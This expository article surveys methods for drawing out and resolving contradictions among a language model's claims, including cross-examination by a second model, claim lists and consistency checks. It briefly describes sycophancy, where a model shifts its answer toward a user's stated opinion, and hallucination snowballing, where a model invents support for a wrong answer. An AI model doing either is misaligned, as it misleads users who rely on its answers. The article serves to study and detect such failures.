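# Questioning language models to find and resolve contradictions in their own claims

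## What it means for a language model to contradict itself

A language model contradicts itself when it makes statements that cannot all be true together. When asked a broad question, such as whether lying is ever right or what caused the First World War, a chatbot usually replies with a few fluent paragraphs. These can contain a dozen separate statements, and nothing in the way the model writes guarantees that they are consistent. A questioner can draw out the statements one at a time, expose a conflict and lead the model to propose a repair. Philosophers have questioned people in this way since Socrates, but it is less clear with a language model than with a person what counts as its view and what counts as a conflict.

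A *claim* is any statement the model has made or agreed to that could be true or false, or right or wrong. A *direct answer* is the model's single reply to a question, with no follow-up.

### In what sense the claims are the model's own

A chat model writes text one piece at a time, each a word or part of a word. At each step, the model computes a probability for every piece that could come next, software picks one, usually with some randomness, and the process repeats with that piece added. The probabilities depend on the model's weights and its *context*. The weights are numbers that are set during training and don't change during a conversation. The context is all the text available to the model at that moment, including the user's messages and the model's own earlier replies. A *fresh context* is a new conversation that contains none of the earlier exchange.

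The same question can therefore get different answers. Changes to the wording or to the earlier conversation shift the probabilities. Even when the context is identical, the random picks can differ, and an early pick influences everything after it. Smolin and Wilder (2026) measured this effect in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*. They had two models reason several times about the same case, such as how likely a player in the party game Werewolf was to be the hidden werewolf, and sampled several probability estimates at the end of each stretch of reasoning. About half the variation in the estimates for a case was associated with differences between the stretches of reasoning.

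So a claim can be called the model's "own" only in a modest sense. *Do LLMs have core beliefs?* (Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla, 2026) uses the word "endorsement" for any output that presents a proposition as true, without assuming any intention or knowledge behind it. That is enough for finding contradictions, since whether two statements conflict doesn't depend on what produced them.

There is some evidence that a model's answers to differently framed prompts can reflect a single degree of belief. Smolin and Wilder gave nine models 16 such prompts about each case, inferred one degree of belief per case, and tested whether it predicted answers they had held back. For the most capable models, it ranked outcomes correctly roughly 80 to 95 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. It did much worse for weak models. The test covered only yes-or-no unknowns, and predictable answers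 can still change during a conversation. Sokol and colleagues found conversations in which models gave up or suspended claims as basic as 2 + 2 = 4. A single reply is best treated as one sample of what a model will say.

### Where the conflict sits

Some contradictions occur within a single reply. For example, a model might write in its opening paragraph that a medicine is safe in pregnancy, then list pregnancy as a reason to avoid it in a table further down. A reader can catch this by reading the whole reply.

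Other contradictions occur between turns of a conversation. Both claims are still in the context, so a question can point the model to them. If the model withdraws the earlier claim, it has revised its position rather than contradicted itself, even if the new answer is worse.

A conflict between separate conversations is harder to see, because someone has to compare the transcripts. It is also harder to interpret. Models generate text with some randomness, so a single conflict may show only that the model was about equally likely to give either answer. To learn whether the wording of the question made the difference, someone has to ask each version repeatedly.

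### Contradiction, incompatible probabilities and tension

*Judgment aggregation, discursive dilemma and reflective equilibrium* (Betz and Richardson, 2022) gives an example of strict *contradiction*, meaning two or more claims that cannot all be true together. In late 2021, the language model XLM-RoBERTa placed Warsaw north of Berlin, Berlin north of Paris, and Paris north of Warsaw. Any two of these claims can be true together, but all three cannot, so a reader who compares claims only in pairs will miss the contradiction.

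A model can contradict itself by giving probabilities that are inconsistent, even if it never flatly denies a claim. The probability that a statement is true and the probability that it is false must add up to 100 percent. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) scored how far models break this rule, with 0 for perfect agreement. The open-weight model Qwen3.8-27B scored 0.122 when it stated its probabilities in words, and 0.293 when the researchers read them off the first piece of its output. Jev, a model that returns probabilities directly, did better at 0.064, but its probabilities for three mutually exclusive options that covered every case still added up to about 114 percent rather than 100.

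A model can also contradict itself across a longer chain of claims. Suppose it puts the chance of a rail strike at 50 percent, and the chance of a late delivery at 80 percent if there is a strike and 20 percent if there is none. By the law of total probability, the overall chance of a late delivery must be 50 percent, so a model that answers 70 percent contradicts its other three estimates. *Latent Coherence* (2026) tested seven frontier models against this law and found that their coherence varied about 4.5-fold. Persistent incoherence was also a sign that the model's judgment was wrong.

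*Tension* is looser than contradiction. The claims could all be true, but they seem to conflict, usually because one is a general principle and another is a verdict that seems to break it. "Lying is wrong" and "you should lie to a murderer about where his victim is hiding" can both be true if the principle allows exceptions, but "lying is always wrong" would contradict the verdict. Smolin and Wilder discuss a conflict between what a model says and what it does, in which it gives an event a 60 percent chance but refuses a 2:1 bet on it, which is worth taking at any probability above one in three. This may not be incoherent, since a cautious gambler might also refuse. In their tests, weaker models often acted only at a higher probability when the prompt described the act as a bet, and this effect largely disappeared in the strongest model.

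Betz and Richardson also list as inconsistent three verdicts from Delphi, a model built to make moral judgments: that it is wrong to hurt a cat to save a dog, wrong to hurt the dog to save the cat, and wrong to let both die. These look more like tension than inconsistency, because someone who thinks that every choice is wrong in some situations can accept all three.

### What a conflict proves

If claims contradict each other, at least one is false, but the contradiction doesn't show which. In the Warsaw case, two of the three are false, because Berlin is slightly north of Warsaw and Warsaw is well north of Paris. If the model resolves the conflict by giving up the claim that Berlin is north of Paris, it is left with the claims that Paris is north of Warsaw and Warsaw is north of Berlin. These are consistent, but the model has dropped its only true claim. The philosopher Donald Davidson makes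 this point about people in general in *Plato's Philosopher*. He argues that some of our beliefs are almost certainly false and we don't know which, so making them consistent may as easily reduce our knowledge as increase it.

Agreement between claims proves even less, because claims can be consistent with each other and all be false. But a consistency check needs no answer key, so it can be used on questions where nobody knows the answer.

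### Two meanings of "self-consistency"

For questioning, *self-consistency* means agreement among a model's own claims. Machine-learning papers often use the word differently. Wang and colleagues used it in 2023 to name a method that has a model work through the same question many times and takes the most common final answer. *Prompting Large Language Models With the Socratic Method* (Chang, 2023) describes this method as majority voting over a diverse set of reasoning paths, and *majority voting over samples* is the clearer name. The method treats each question separately and doesn't check whether its answers to different questions agree.

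*Position* (Pres, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a general definition of the first sense. Ordinary training and testing score each output separately. The paper proposes a consistency function, φ, that scores a set of inputs and the model's outputs together. In its simplest form, φ encodes the rule that if the inputs are related in a certain way, the outputs must be related in a matching way. The score is 0 when the model follows the rule and −1 when it breaks it. The choice of relation determines which kind of consistency φ measures.

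*Invariance* means that a given change in the input should not change the answer. For example, if two users ask the same factual question and one mentions a preferred answer, the model should give both the same answer. A model that shifts its answer towards the user's opinion, which researchers call sycophancy, violates invariance, even though each reply may look coherent by itself.

*Equivariance* means that a change in the input should bring a corresponding change in the output. Pres and colleagues imagine training a model to accept that Meiji was the last emperor of modern Japan. The model should then reject the statement that the Meiji era fell in Japan's feudal period. The claim about the last emperor is false, but a model that applied its consequences consistently could still earn a perfect score. Their formal rule for equivariance also needs care, because it requires contradictory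 inputs to get contradictory verdicts. "Rome is the capital of France" and "Berlin is the capital of France" contradict each other, but a sensible model rejects both.

The definition also covers whether a model's description of itself matches its behaviour. For example, if a model states that it would refuse one request and grant another, φ compares that statement with what the model does when it receives them.

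Pres and colleagues concede that a model can satisfy such a function in useless ways, such as by becoming so cautious that it never makes claims that could conflict. They also don't argue for perfect consistency, because in some tasks it is better for answers to vary with context.

### One source of inconsistency

According to Betz and Richardson, a model trained on mostly sensible writing can hold contradictory claims because it learns from many authors at once. It absorbs their views sentence by sentence, giving each sentence roughly as much confidence as the share of authors who support it. The model's claims can therefore be inconsistent even when each author is consistent. The three imaginary authors below each have a definite opinion about the order of the cities from north to south.

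| | Order, north to south | Warsaw north of Berlin? | Berlin north of Paris? | Paris north of Warsaw? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Author 1 | Warsaw, Berlin, Paris | Yes | Yes | No |
| Author 2 | Berlin, Paris, Warsaw | No | Yes | Yes |
| Author 3 | Paris, Warsaw, Berlin | Yes | No | Yes |
| Majority | none possible | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Every author is consistent but mistaken. The majority view is impossible, and it forms the same circle as XLM-RoBERTa's answers, though nobody has shown that those answers arose this way.

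Condorcet found such circles in voting in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief Merging and Judgment Aggregation* gives a courtroom version, in which most judges agree that a contract forbade an act and most agree that the defendant did it, yet most find the defendant not liable. Philip Pettit named the general problem the *discursive dilemma*. The problem requires at least three linked claims, because a majority of consistent people never endorses both a statement and its denial. Majority voting over a language model's samples can produce the same kind of contradiction when each question is voted on separately.

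To test the idea, Betz and Richardson simulated 120 societies of 5, 15 or 25 authors. Each author ranked items in a consistent order and wrote texts in an artificial language that can express only comparisons, such as one player being taller than another. They then trained a separate model on each society's texts. Where most authors had expressed a view on a sentence, the model's confidence in it was close to the share who agreed. Some models violated up to one in five constraints of the form "if A is taller than B and B than C, then A is taller than C". Models tended to violate more of these constraints when their authors' pooled votes also violated more, with a correlation of 0.54. This supports the account but leaves most of the variation between models unexplained.

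Betz and Richardson then used self-training to reduce the contradictions. In each of 600 rounds, the model started from sentences it rated likely, wrote texts that drew consequences from them, and trained on those texts. Among models that had learned from 15 widely disagreeing authors, violations fell from roughly 15 percent to under 4. More training on the original texts did not bring a comparable improvement. Self-training probably worked because the model's texts sometimes reached conclusions it had rated improbable, and training on them made its other ratings more consistent. The artificial world contained no facts, so the experiment cannot show whether the models moved closer to the truth, and Betz and Richardson leave open whether the results extend to models of natural language. Self-training also changes the model's weights, whereas a conversation changes only its context, so a repair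 made in conversation is lost when a new conversation starts.

### Elenchus and reflective equilibrium

*Elenchus* is the Greek name for the cross-examination Socrates conducts in Plato's early dialogues, where he asks questions to test whether a claim is consistent with the other things a person says. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Socrates (469–399 BC)* (1998), the respondent states a thesis, Socrates draws out clarifications and further opinions, and then he argues that these contradict the thesis. Euthyphro, for example, defines the pious as whatever pleases all the gods and accepts ideas that conflict with this, and Socrates tells him the definition is false. But the contradiction shows only that at least one of the claims is false, which *Socratic philosophizing* (2020) calls the problem of the elenchus. Davidson stresses that Socrates also insisted people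 answer with their real opinions, and nothing guarantees that a model does. Chang applied the method to prompting GPT-3, though the questions mostly tested the reasoning in a document rather than the model's own claims.

*Reflective equilibrium*, a method most associated with the philosopher John Rawls, is a way to resolve this sort of conflict. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* describes a process in which a person weighs arguments and theories, revising general principles to fit particular judgments and judgments to fit principles, until the two agree. In the case of the murderer at the door, one can add an exception to the rule against lying or give up the verdict that the lie is right. Either change is a *reconciliation*, a proposed change to one or more claims that removes a contradiction or tension. The narrow form of the method fits principles to one's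 first judgments and changes little else. In the wide form, one also considers rival principles and the arguments for them, and anything may be revised. Critics object that the result may be a coherent fiction. Defenders answer that a view that has survived so much comparison is better supported than one that hasn't. This reply offers little support for the narrow form, in which the first judgments face hardly any competition.

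## Drawing out claims and choosing the questions

A questioner can find a contradiction only after the model has made claims definite enough to conflict, and a reply to a broad question may contain few such claims. Suppose someone asks a chatbot how birds reproduce and gets this reply: "Female birds lay eggs, usually in spring, and in most species a parent keeps them warm until they hatch. Courtship can be elaborate. A peacock, for example, spreads his train to impress a peahen, the female of the species."

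These claims are consistent. But suppose the model also answers no when asked whether a peahen can lay eggs. It has now claimed that a peahen is a female bird, that female birds can lay eggs, and that a peahen cannot. The first two claims were already in its reply, but the model made the third only because someone asked.

### Why a broad question hides conflicts

Hedges such as "usually" and "in most species" make contradictions harder to find, because a single exception can't contradict a claim that allows for exceptions. These hedges are often accurate, but without a number or a list of exceptions they rule out very little, and a model can write one whether or not it can name an exception. Asking the model which species are the exceptions gets a claim that someone can check.

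Scope causes more trouble, because a sentence can leave it out without sounding vague. "Ducks lay eggs" is true of ducks as a species but not of every duck. In Language Log's *Conversations with GPT-3*, a record of exchanges with an early OpenAI model, GPT-3 answered that ducks lay eggs and, two questions later, that all ducks do. In another conversation it answered that eggs come from chickens, that roosters don't lay eggs, and then that roosters aren't chickens. The last answer is wrong, but it keeps "chickens lay eggs" free of exceptions. Nobody could have predicted that answer from the original sentence. Current models make far fewer factual errors about poultry, but they still write general sentences without stating their scope.

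Two claims can also be so far apart, in different paragraphs or conversations, that neither the model nor the reader compares them. People have the same problem. Sommer and Lombrozo, in *Do Whales Have Hair?*, wrote sets of questions that made related beliefs easier or harder to bring to mind. In two experiments, with 500 and 274 participants, they identified inconsistent beliefs that individuals held at the same time. Someone might believe, for instance, that whales are mammals, that mammals have hair and that whales have none.

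Reminding a language model of a belief means putting that belief in its context. *BeliefBank* (2021) describes a model that answered yes when asked whether a swallow has gills, but no when reminded of its earlier answer that a swallow is not a fish. The conflict between having gills and not being a fish stayed hidden until the claim about fish was in the context.

### Turning a reply into a numbered list

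The questioner can fix this by rewriting the reply as a list of single claims, each of which a reader could judge without seeing the rest. A sentence joined by "and" usually becomes two items. The questioner replaces pronouns and phrases such as "this effect" with what they refer to, because they are unclear once the item stands alone. Next to each claim, the questioner notes its scope (which things, where, when, how often) and how confident the reply sounded. Most of the reply about birds fits in five lines.

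| No. | Claim | Scope | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Female birds can lay eggs. | Not stated | No hedge |
| 2 | Female birds lay their eggs in spring. | "Usually"; no region given | Hedged |
| 3 | A parent keeps the eggs warm until they hatch. | "In most species" | No hedge |
| 4 | A peacock spreads his train to impress a peahen. | Peafowl | No hedge |
| 5 | A peahen is a female bird. | Every peahen | No hedge |

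Claim 1 changes the reply's "lay" to "can lay", which seems to be what the sentence meant. A chick can't lay eggs, so the claim must be about species and not about every individual. If it holds for every species, claims 1 and 5 contradict the statement that a peahen cannot lay eggs. If female birds can lay eggs only as a general rule, the peahen could be an exception, and there is a tension but no strict contradiction. The questioner should therefore settle the scope before alleging a conflict, for example by asking, "Is there any species of bird whose females can't lay eggs?"

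Scope words cause errors in automated systems too. In *Language Models with Rationality*, Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues (2023) examined 50 questions that their system had answered wrongly. In one case, the model reasoned from "some animals catch their prey with trickery" and "a spider is a kind of animal" to the conclusion that spiders do so. Another question asked which kind of water reservoir could always provide fresh water. The model took "always" literally and rejected the expected answer, mountain glaciers, because glaciers will not always exist. The researchers counted this as an error but conceded that the model was arguably right.

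The wording of a reply is only a first indication of the model's confidence. If the strength of a claim matters, the questioner can ask for a percentage, but the percentage is a new claim and may vary between runs, as the estimates in the Werewolf experiments did. It also helps to record whether the model volunteered each claim or merely agreed to it. A volunteered claim carries more weight, because agreement may be partly due to a leading question.

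### Extracting claims or asking afresh

A questioner can take claims from the model's reply, or ask the model a set of narrower questions and use the answers as the claims. The two methods provide different information.

Extraction shows what a particular reply commits the model to, which is what matters to anyone about to rely on that reply. But it requires interpreting the text, which software does badly. In *Cross-Examiner*, Villa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tried a standard extraction tool and several language models on explanations of at most four sentences. Both methods often missed important information and returned imprecise items.

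Narrow questions let the questioner set the scope in advance, and their answers need little interpretation. *LM vs LM* (Cohen, Hamri and colleagues, 2023) made the answers usable by adding an instruction to phrase them as claims. However, every answer is a fresh sample, so it may differ from the original reply by chance. Answers to separate questions may also fail to reflect a comparison that the original question required. For example, one question in Kassner and colleagues' work was whether a giraffe or a spider gives live birth. Asked about each animal separately, the model accepted that both do, and it was more confident about the spider.

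It makes sense to use both. The questioner first extracts the list of claims, then asks the model about the most important ones several times each, in fresh contexts. If the model usually denies a claim it made in the reply, that conflict is already worth pursuing. Asking again in the original conversation is a weaker check, because the reply is still in the context and the model may just repeat it.

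### Kinds of question

Once a claim is on the list, a questioner can test how it relates to other things the model will say. The table gives an example of each main kind of question.

| Kind | Claim already made | Question | Answer that fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | Eagles are birds. | Is an eagle a type of bird? | Yes |
| Negation | Eagles are birds. | Is it false that eagles are birds? | No |
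| Implication | Birds have wings, and a blackbird is a bird. | Do blackbirds have wings? | Yes |
| Converse | An elephant is bigger than a horse. | Is a horse smaller than an elephant? | Yes |
| Reasons | Heating ice will leave a puddle. | Why? Then, separately: is that reason true, and does it support the claim? | A reason that passes both checks |
| Case under a principle | It is always wrong to break a promise. | Is it wrong to break a promise to meet a friend in order to drive an injured stranger to hospital? | Yes |
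| Reconstruction | The stars were Humphrey Bogart, Ingrid Bergman and Paul Henreid. | Which film had this cast? | The film in the original question, *Casablanca* |

A paraphrase must keep the claim's meaning, and a negation must deny exactly what the claim asserted. "The drug is dangerous" is a poor negation of "the drug is safe", since a cautious model might reject both because the risk depends on the dose. "Is it false that the drug is safe?" is clumsier but leaves no third option.

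To test a model's consistency on an implication, the questioner first has to establish that the model accepts the premises. *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (2024) builds this into its scoring. It uses sets of three statements, such as "birds have wings", "a blackbird is a bird" and "blackbirds have wings". A model scores 1 if it accepts all three and 0 if it accepts the first two but denies the third. If it doesn't accept both premises, the set doesn't count, since a model that denies that birds have wings can consistently deny that blackbirds do.

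A model can do well on one kind of question and badly on another, so testing only one kind can greatly overstate its consistency. *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?* (2021) tested models of about 100 million parameters, which is very small by today's standards. On a set of implications, the model got the implied statement right 86 percent of the time, but it was consistent on the contrapositive only 17 percent of the time. The contrapositive reverses and negates an implication. For example, if being a bird implies having wings, then a thing without wings isn't a bird.

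Reversing a claim doesn't always produce another claim that the model must accept. If one thing is bigger than another, the second must be smaller than the first, as *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (2022) points out. But "all peahens are birds" doesn't imply that all birds are peahens, so a model that accepts the first and rejects the second is right. Asking "are all birds peahens?" can show whether the model has understood the claim, but answering no doesn't contradict it.

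Asking a model for its reasons reveals claims that its original reply never mentioned. In Kassner and colleagues' system, REFLEX, the model first generates statements that would together establish an answer. The system then asks whether each statement is true and, separately, whether the statements imply the answer. It repeats this process on the statements themselves, up to a set depth. (*Maieutic Prompting (2022)* also uses a model's explanations, inferring an answer from them even when they are inconsistent.) In one case the model correctly marked as true that heating ice will melt it, that melting ice will result in a puddle, and that these statements imply that heating ice will leave a puddle, yet it had wrongly rejected that conclusion. At other times the reasons are inadequate. In about 30 percent of the 50 failures, the system never generated the one rule it needed. For example, it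 concluded that a person can't survive the loss of a lung because it generated no rule about having two lungs.

A case under a principle is an implication question whose premise is a general rule, often a moral one. As with the rule against lying, an answer strictly contradicts the rule only if the rule contains the word "always".

Reconstruction means working back from an answer to the question. InterrogateLLM (Yehuda et al., 2024) uses this idea to detect invented answers. It shows the model an answer, has it write the question several times, and measures how close the results are to the real question. If the answer lists the wrong actors for a film, the model will probably reconstruct a question about a different film, or fail to identify one. The method works best on detailed answers. "Paris" is the answer to thousands of questions, so failing to recover the right one wouldn't show that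 the answer was invented. The method can also miss a wrong answer that restates the question, such as "The capital of Australia is Sydney", because the question is easy to recover from it.

Whatever the kind, the wording should not hint at the answer the questioner hopes for, since models often go along with such hints.

### LM vs LM

Cohen and colleagues automated this sort of questioning, taking the idea from the cross-examination of witnesses in court. One language model, the examiner, questions another, the examinee, about a single claim and then decides whether the claim is true. The same model can serve as both if it is given different instructions for each role.

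Given the claim, the examiner writes a first batch of questions. Cohen and colleagues told GPT-3 to imagine trying to prove the claim wrong, but told ChatGPT to gather background information with short questions and verify the claim. The examinee is told that the questions concern its claim, and answers them. The examiner then reads the answers and decides whether to ask more, for up to five turns. Finally, it declares the claim correct or incorrect. If it gives no clear verdict, which happened in 9 to 15 percent of cases, the procedure treats the claim as rejected.

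In the paper's main example, the examinee claims that Augustus was the first Roman emperor to sport a beard. Under questioning, it replies that beards were not common among Roman emperors and that no known record or painting shows Augustus with one. The examiner rejects the claim. These answers make the claim look unlikely but don't contradict it, since a first bearded emperor could have had few imitators and left no portrait. The examiner also mentions that Augustus was known for promoting a clean-shaven look, which the examinee had not said. The verdict therefore rests partly on what the examiner already knew, and Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that further analysis is needed to determine whether examiners really use the examination in their decisions.

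Cohen and colleagues tested the procedure on four sets of factual questions, with 1,000 questions from each. When ChatGPT examined its own claims, a single examination caught 71 to 77 percent of the false ones, while asking the model whether it was sure caught 18 to 36 percent. Of the claims that the examiner rejected, 75 to 85 percent were false, so a rejection was good evidence of an error but far from proof. Taking the majority verdict of three examinations raised the share of false claims caught to between 76 and 84 percent.

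The value of the follow-up questions is less clear. The paper uses F1, a score out of 100 that combines how many false claims the examiner caught with how often its rejections were right. It reports that GPT-3's score on one set of questions fell from 78 to 68.3 without follow-ups, but the 78 comes from the majority of three examinations. A single examination with follow-ups scored 68.5. Across the four sets, a single examination with follow-ups and the version without them differed by only 0.2 to 3.9 points, so repetition may explain much of the larger drop.

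The researchers also read 96 of the examinations. The examiner rephrased the original question in about 60 percent of them and asked for evidence in about 30 percent. ChatGPT broke the claim into smaller questions in about three quarters of its examinations. For example, to test a claim about which of the Pevensie children in C. S. Lewis's novel is the second oldest, it asked for their birth order and ages, then who came second. ChatGPT asked about what the claim implied in 87.5 percent of its correct detections. Such questions are worth trying, though the figure doesn't show that they exposed the errors.

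In about 80 percent of the cases where the examiner accepted a false claim, the examinee had also given at least one other false answer. One examinee had claimed that an octahedron has eight vertices. When asked how many it has, it repeated the number and added that three edges meet at each. An octahedron has six vertices, with four edges at each. Eight vertices with three edges at each describes a cube, so the two false statements were consistent with each other. The examiner could have kept asking how the parts fit together for a long time without exposing the mistake.

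The test used models from 2023 and covered short factual answers. A broad reply contains many claims, and the procedure would need to examine each one.

### Cross-Examiner

An examiner that judges answers by impression can be hard to check. Villa and colleagues tried to make the test more explicit by predicting, before asking a question, how a consistent model would answer it. Their system questions a model about its explanation of a multiple-choice answer.

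The system first breaks the question and the explanation into short statements of the form subject, predicate, object. It then looks for a pattern among them, preferably a path, in which the question links a person to an activity and the explanation contains a statement about that activity. If it finds no path, it looks for a branch, in which the question and the explanation each contain a statement about the same person. If it finds neither, it uses a single statement from the explanation, or else one from the question. A language model then turns the chosen statements into a yes-or-no question, and the system works out the expected answer from the pattern and any negation in it. If the questioned model gives the other answer, the system records an inconsistency.

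In the paper's example, a Jewish guest at a charity dinner was donating items for auction and a Sikh guest was handing out flyers. Asked who was giving, the model explained that the Jewish guest was giving items and the Sikh guest was giving information, then chose the Sikh guest. Cross-Examiner generated the question of whether donating items implies giving items, with yes as the expected answer, based on the explanation. It also asked whether donating items is giving, with no as the expected answer, presumably because the model hadn't chosen the guest who donated. These expected answers conflict. When an explanation doesn't fit the answer it is supposed to support, there may be no single answer that a consistent model would give. Villa and colleagues report that such mismatches sometimes occurred and that their system can't detect them, so a person running a session should look for them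 before writing any questions.

Annotators graded the system's questions. A question earned the top score of 4 if it was a coherent yes-or-no question that could expose a contradiction and came with the right expected answer. The best version of the system earned a 4 on 45 percent of its attempts and produced nothing usable on 30 percent. The rest were poor. When a language model wrote the questions by itself, the best version earned a 4 on 38.3 percent and rarely failed outright, but 45 percent of its questions couldn't expose a contradiction.

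This is weak evidence for the more elaborate system. All the questions came from 20 explanations by one older model, Flan-UL2, so 45 percent amounts to about 18 good questions out of 40, against 23 out of 60. The scores also measure the quality of the questions, not how many real contradictions they uncovered. Writing down the expected answer first seems more useful. It forces the questioner to say exactly which claims the question connects, and it keeps a merely surprising answer from being mistaken for a contradiction. The annotators gave lower marks on average when the system had to write more questions at once. The share with the top score fell from 37.5 percent with one question per explanation to 21.7 percent with three.

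### Checking reasons without the original context

In both procedures, a model that has made a false claim may go on to invent support for it. *Automating Consistency*, a short online post, proposes a way around this. The model makes a claim and gives statements to support it. The questioner then removes the context and asks whether each statement is true. The questioner also asks, separately, whether the statement would support the claim if it were true. The questioner then repeats both checks on the reasons for those statements, and so on.

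Suppose a model claims that a town's new bridge reduced traffic accidents, because accidents fell after it opened. A fresh context may remove the pressure to defend that claim. The model can then judge separately whether accidents fell and whether a fall after the opening would show that the bridge caused it. It might accept the fact but reject the inference. Asking "is your argument right?" in the original conversation would combine the two questions. Chain-of-Verification, a method in which a model checks a draft by answering separate questions about it, can use a similar separation.

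The post presents the idea as a quick thought about training and reports no experiment. In that training, a model would lose reward whenever a supporting statement failed either check. A person can use the checks without training anything. The checks work only if each statement is extracted carefully enough to make sense on its own, because "accidents fell after it opened" is useless in a context that doesn't mention the bridge. The checks also miss falsehoods that agree with each other. For example, the model that mistook an octahedron for a cube might well have confirmed in a fresh context that three edges meet at each vertex.

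### How the work grows

Comparing claims by hand soon becomes slow as their number grows. There are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs among *n* claims, and the number of sets of three, *n*(*n* − 1)(*n* − 2)/6, grows even faster.

| Claims | Pairs | Sets of three |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 10 |
| 10 | 45 | 120 |
| 30 | 435 | 4,060 |
| 100 | 4,950 | 161,700 |

A checker that compares more pairs is also more likely to report a conflict somewhere, as Song, Son and Lee (2025) point out in *Introducing Verification Task of Set Consistency with Set-Consistency Energy Networks*. If a checker wrongly reported a conflict in 1 percent of consistent pairs, and its errors were independent, it would have about a 99 percent chance of raising at least one false alarm among 435 consistent pairs.

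Even a perfect comparison of pairs would miss the conflict about the peahen, just as it would miss the one about Warsaw, Berlin and Paris. The three claims are that a peahen is a female bird, that female birds can lay eggs, and that a peahen can't lay eggs. They contradict each other only when taken together. The first and third can both be true if some female birds can't lay eggs, and the second and third can both be true if a peahen isn't a female bird. The first and second obviously don't conflict. Song and colleagues give an example with the same property, in which a train arrives at either 8 or 9, does not arrive at 8, and does not arrive at 9.

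Comparing claims in pairs can still show a questioner where to look, though a low consistency rating isn't itself a contradiction. *Prospects for inconsistency detection using large language models and sheaves (2024)* had ChatGPT rate the consistency of pairs drawn from three claims: that the earth is flat, that it has a blue sky, and that flat planets have red skies. ChatGPT gave lower ratings to the pair about the flat earth and flat planets because the two claims were connected, although both could be true.

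A more direct approach is to combine two claims in an implication question, such as "If a peahen is a female bird, and females of every bird species can lay eggs, can a peahen lay eggs?" If the model answers yes, it contradicts its earlier denial that a peahen can lay eggs, which reduces a conflict among three claims to a conflict between two. To find claims to combine, the questioner can look for ones that share a term. "Female bird" links the claim that a peahen is a female bird to the claim that female birds can lay eggs, and "lay eggs" links that second claim to the denial. The questioner can leave claims about nests and courtship for later.

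Another option is to give a model the whole list and ask whether everything on it can be true at once. This works best with short lists. *LogiConBench* (2026) gave 14 models sets of statements labelled true or false and asked whether the labels led to a contradiction. Without worked examples in the prompt, GPT-5 correctly identified 88 percent of consistent sets of two statements but only 78 percent of consistent sets of five. It caught 97 percent of the inconsistent sets of five, so its main weakness with longer sets was reporting conflicts that weren't there. The statements were artificial and newer models may do better, but a model's report of a conflict in a long list needs checking.

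It also helps to ask for the smallest group of claims that can't all be true. *Global Consistency Repair for Natural-Language Claim Sets* (He, Kirschbaum and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) describes a method that finds such groups by repeatedly splitting the list. Suppose a list has eight claims, and the three about the peahen are numbers 2, 5 and 7. A judge, which can be a language model, finds that the whole list is inconsistent but that claims 1 to 4 are consistent by themselves, as are claims 5 to 8, so the conflict must involve claims from both halves. The method keeps claims 5 to 8 and adds back parts of the first half until it finds that claim 2 is enough to restore the conflict. It then keeps claim 2 and narrows down claims 5 to 8 in the same way, which leaves 5 and 7. This takes nine checks if the judge makes no mistakes, whereas comparing all 28 pairs would find nothing, because any two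 of the three claims are consistent.

He and colleagues tested the method on lists of about 30 claims with planted contradictions, removing claims from each conflict until the judge found the rest consistent. On lists built from small factual edits to Wikipedia, Claude Opus 4.6 kept 57 percent of the claims it should have kept when it had to pick out the largest consistent set in one go, and 97 percent when it used the splitting method. On another collection, where the conflicts were often simpler, the same model did slightly better in one go, keeping 98 percent compared with 96 percent for the splitting method. The advantage therefore depends on how hard the conflicts are to locate. Each planted contradiction in the Wikipedia lists involved only two claims, so the large improvement on those lists doesn't show how well the method finds conflicts like the peahen's, which appear only when three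 claims are combined.

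## Getting the model to see a conflict

Once the claims are written down, the questioner has to find out whether the model recognises that some of them conflict. Suppose a chatbot planning a city trip claims that a museum is closed to visitors on Mondays, then several paragraphs later claims that visitors can join a free tour of its galleries on Monday mornings. The questioner can ask about the two claims in the same conversation, or copy them into a fresh context and ask there.

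Questioning the model in the same conversation keeps the context that shows what each claim referred to, but it also keeps the model's earlier replies, which its new answers tend to follow. A fresh context removes that influence but may also lose a qualification that made the claims compatible, such as a note that the tour runs only in summer. The evidence mostly favours a fresh context, though by less than some of the best-known figures suggest.

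### Early evidence from separate checks

*Self-Contradictory Hallucinations of LLMs* (Mündler, He and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that made a model state the same fact twice. The model first wrote a short encyclopedia-style description of a person or thing. From each sentence, software extracted a subject, a relation and an object, such as "he", "was born" and a date. The system then gave the model the text before that sentence, along with the subject and relation but not the object, and prompted it to write the next sentence. ChatGPT first wrote that the computer scientist William T. Freeman was born on August 15, 1955, but gave 1960 when it wrote the sentence again.

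A separate prompt then gave a model both sentences and the opening of the description, and asked it to explain whether the sentences contradicted each other before answering yes or no. Asking for the explanation first worked better than the alternatives the researchers tried. ChatGPT correctly found a contradiction in the Freeman case, where both dates were wrong because he was born in 1957. Both sentences were false in 63.1 percent of the contradictions ChatGPT produced, so picking one of the two would often have left an error in place.

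The method produced a contradiction for 17.7 percent of ChatGPT's sentences and 15.7 percent of GPT-4's. A reader of the original descriptions would have found far fewer, because the second sentence of each contradictory pair never appeared in them. The percentages come closer to measuring how often a model's facts changed when it had to state them again.

ChatGPT caught 83.2 percent of the contradictions in its own text, and 84.2 percent of the pairs it flagged were real contradictions. On text from four models, its F1 score, which combines those two measures, was close to 80 out of 100. Weaker models missed most of the contradictions. Llama 2 70B caught 45.8 percent and Vicuna-13B caught 25.1 percent, although at least nine in ten of the pairs they flagged were real contradictions. These models date from 2023, so the figures are mainly of historical interest.

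Zhang, Press and colleagues found in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* that a model that gave a wrong answer would often invent support for it. For example, after wrongly stating that a number was not prime, it might name two factors whose product was a different number. When the researchers showed the models their false supporting claims separately, ChatGPT identified 67 percent of them as false and GPT-4 identified 87 percent. The models evidently had enough knowledge to reject many of the claims they had just made. But the original prompt hadn't asked them to check their claims, so the improvement could have come from the request to check as well as from the separation.

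### The same error in a different turn

In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) kept the error the same and changed only whether it appeared in text marked as the user's turn or the model's turn. In one version, a user asks what 1 + 1 is, the model's reply begins with the wrong answer, 3, and the model continues from there. In the other, the user's message contains both the question and the wrong answer, and the model writes a new reply. In Tsui's example, the model corrected the error in the user's turn but not in its own.

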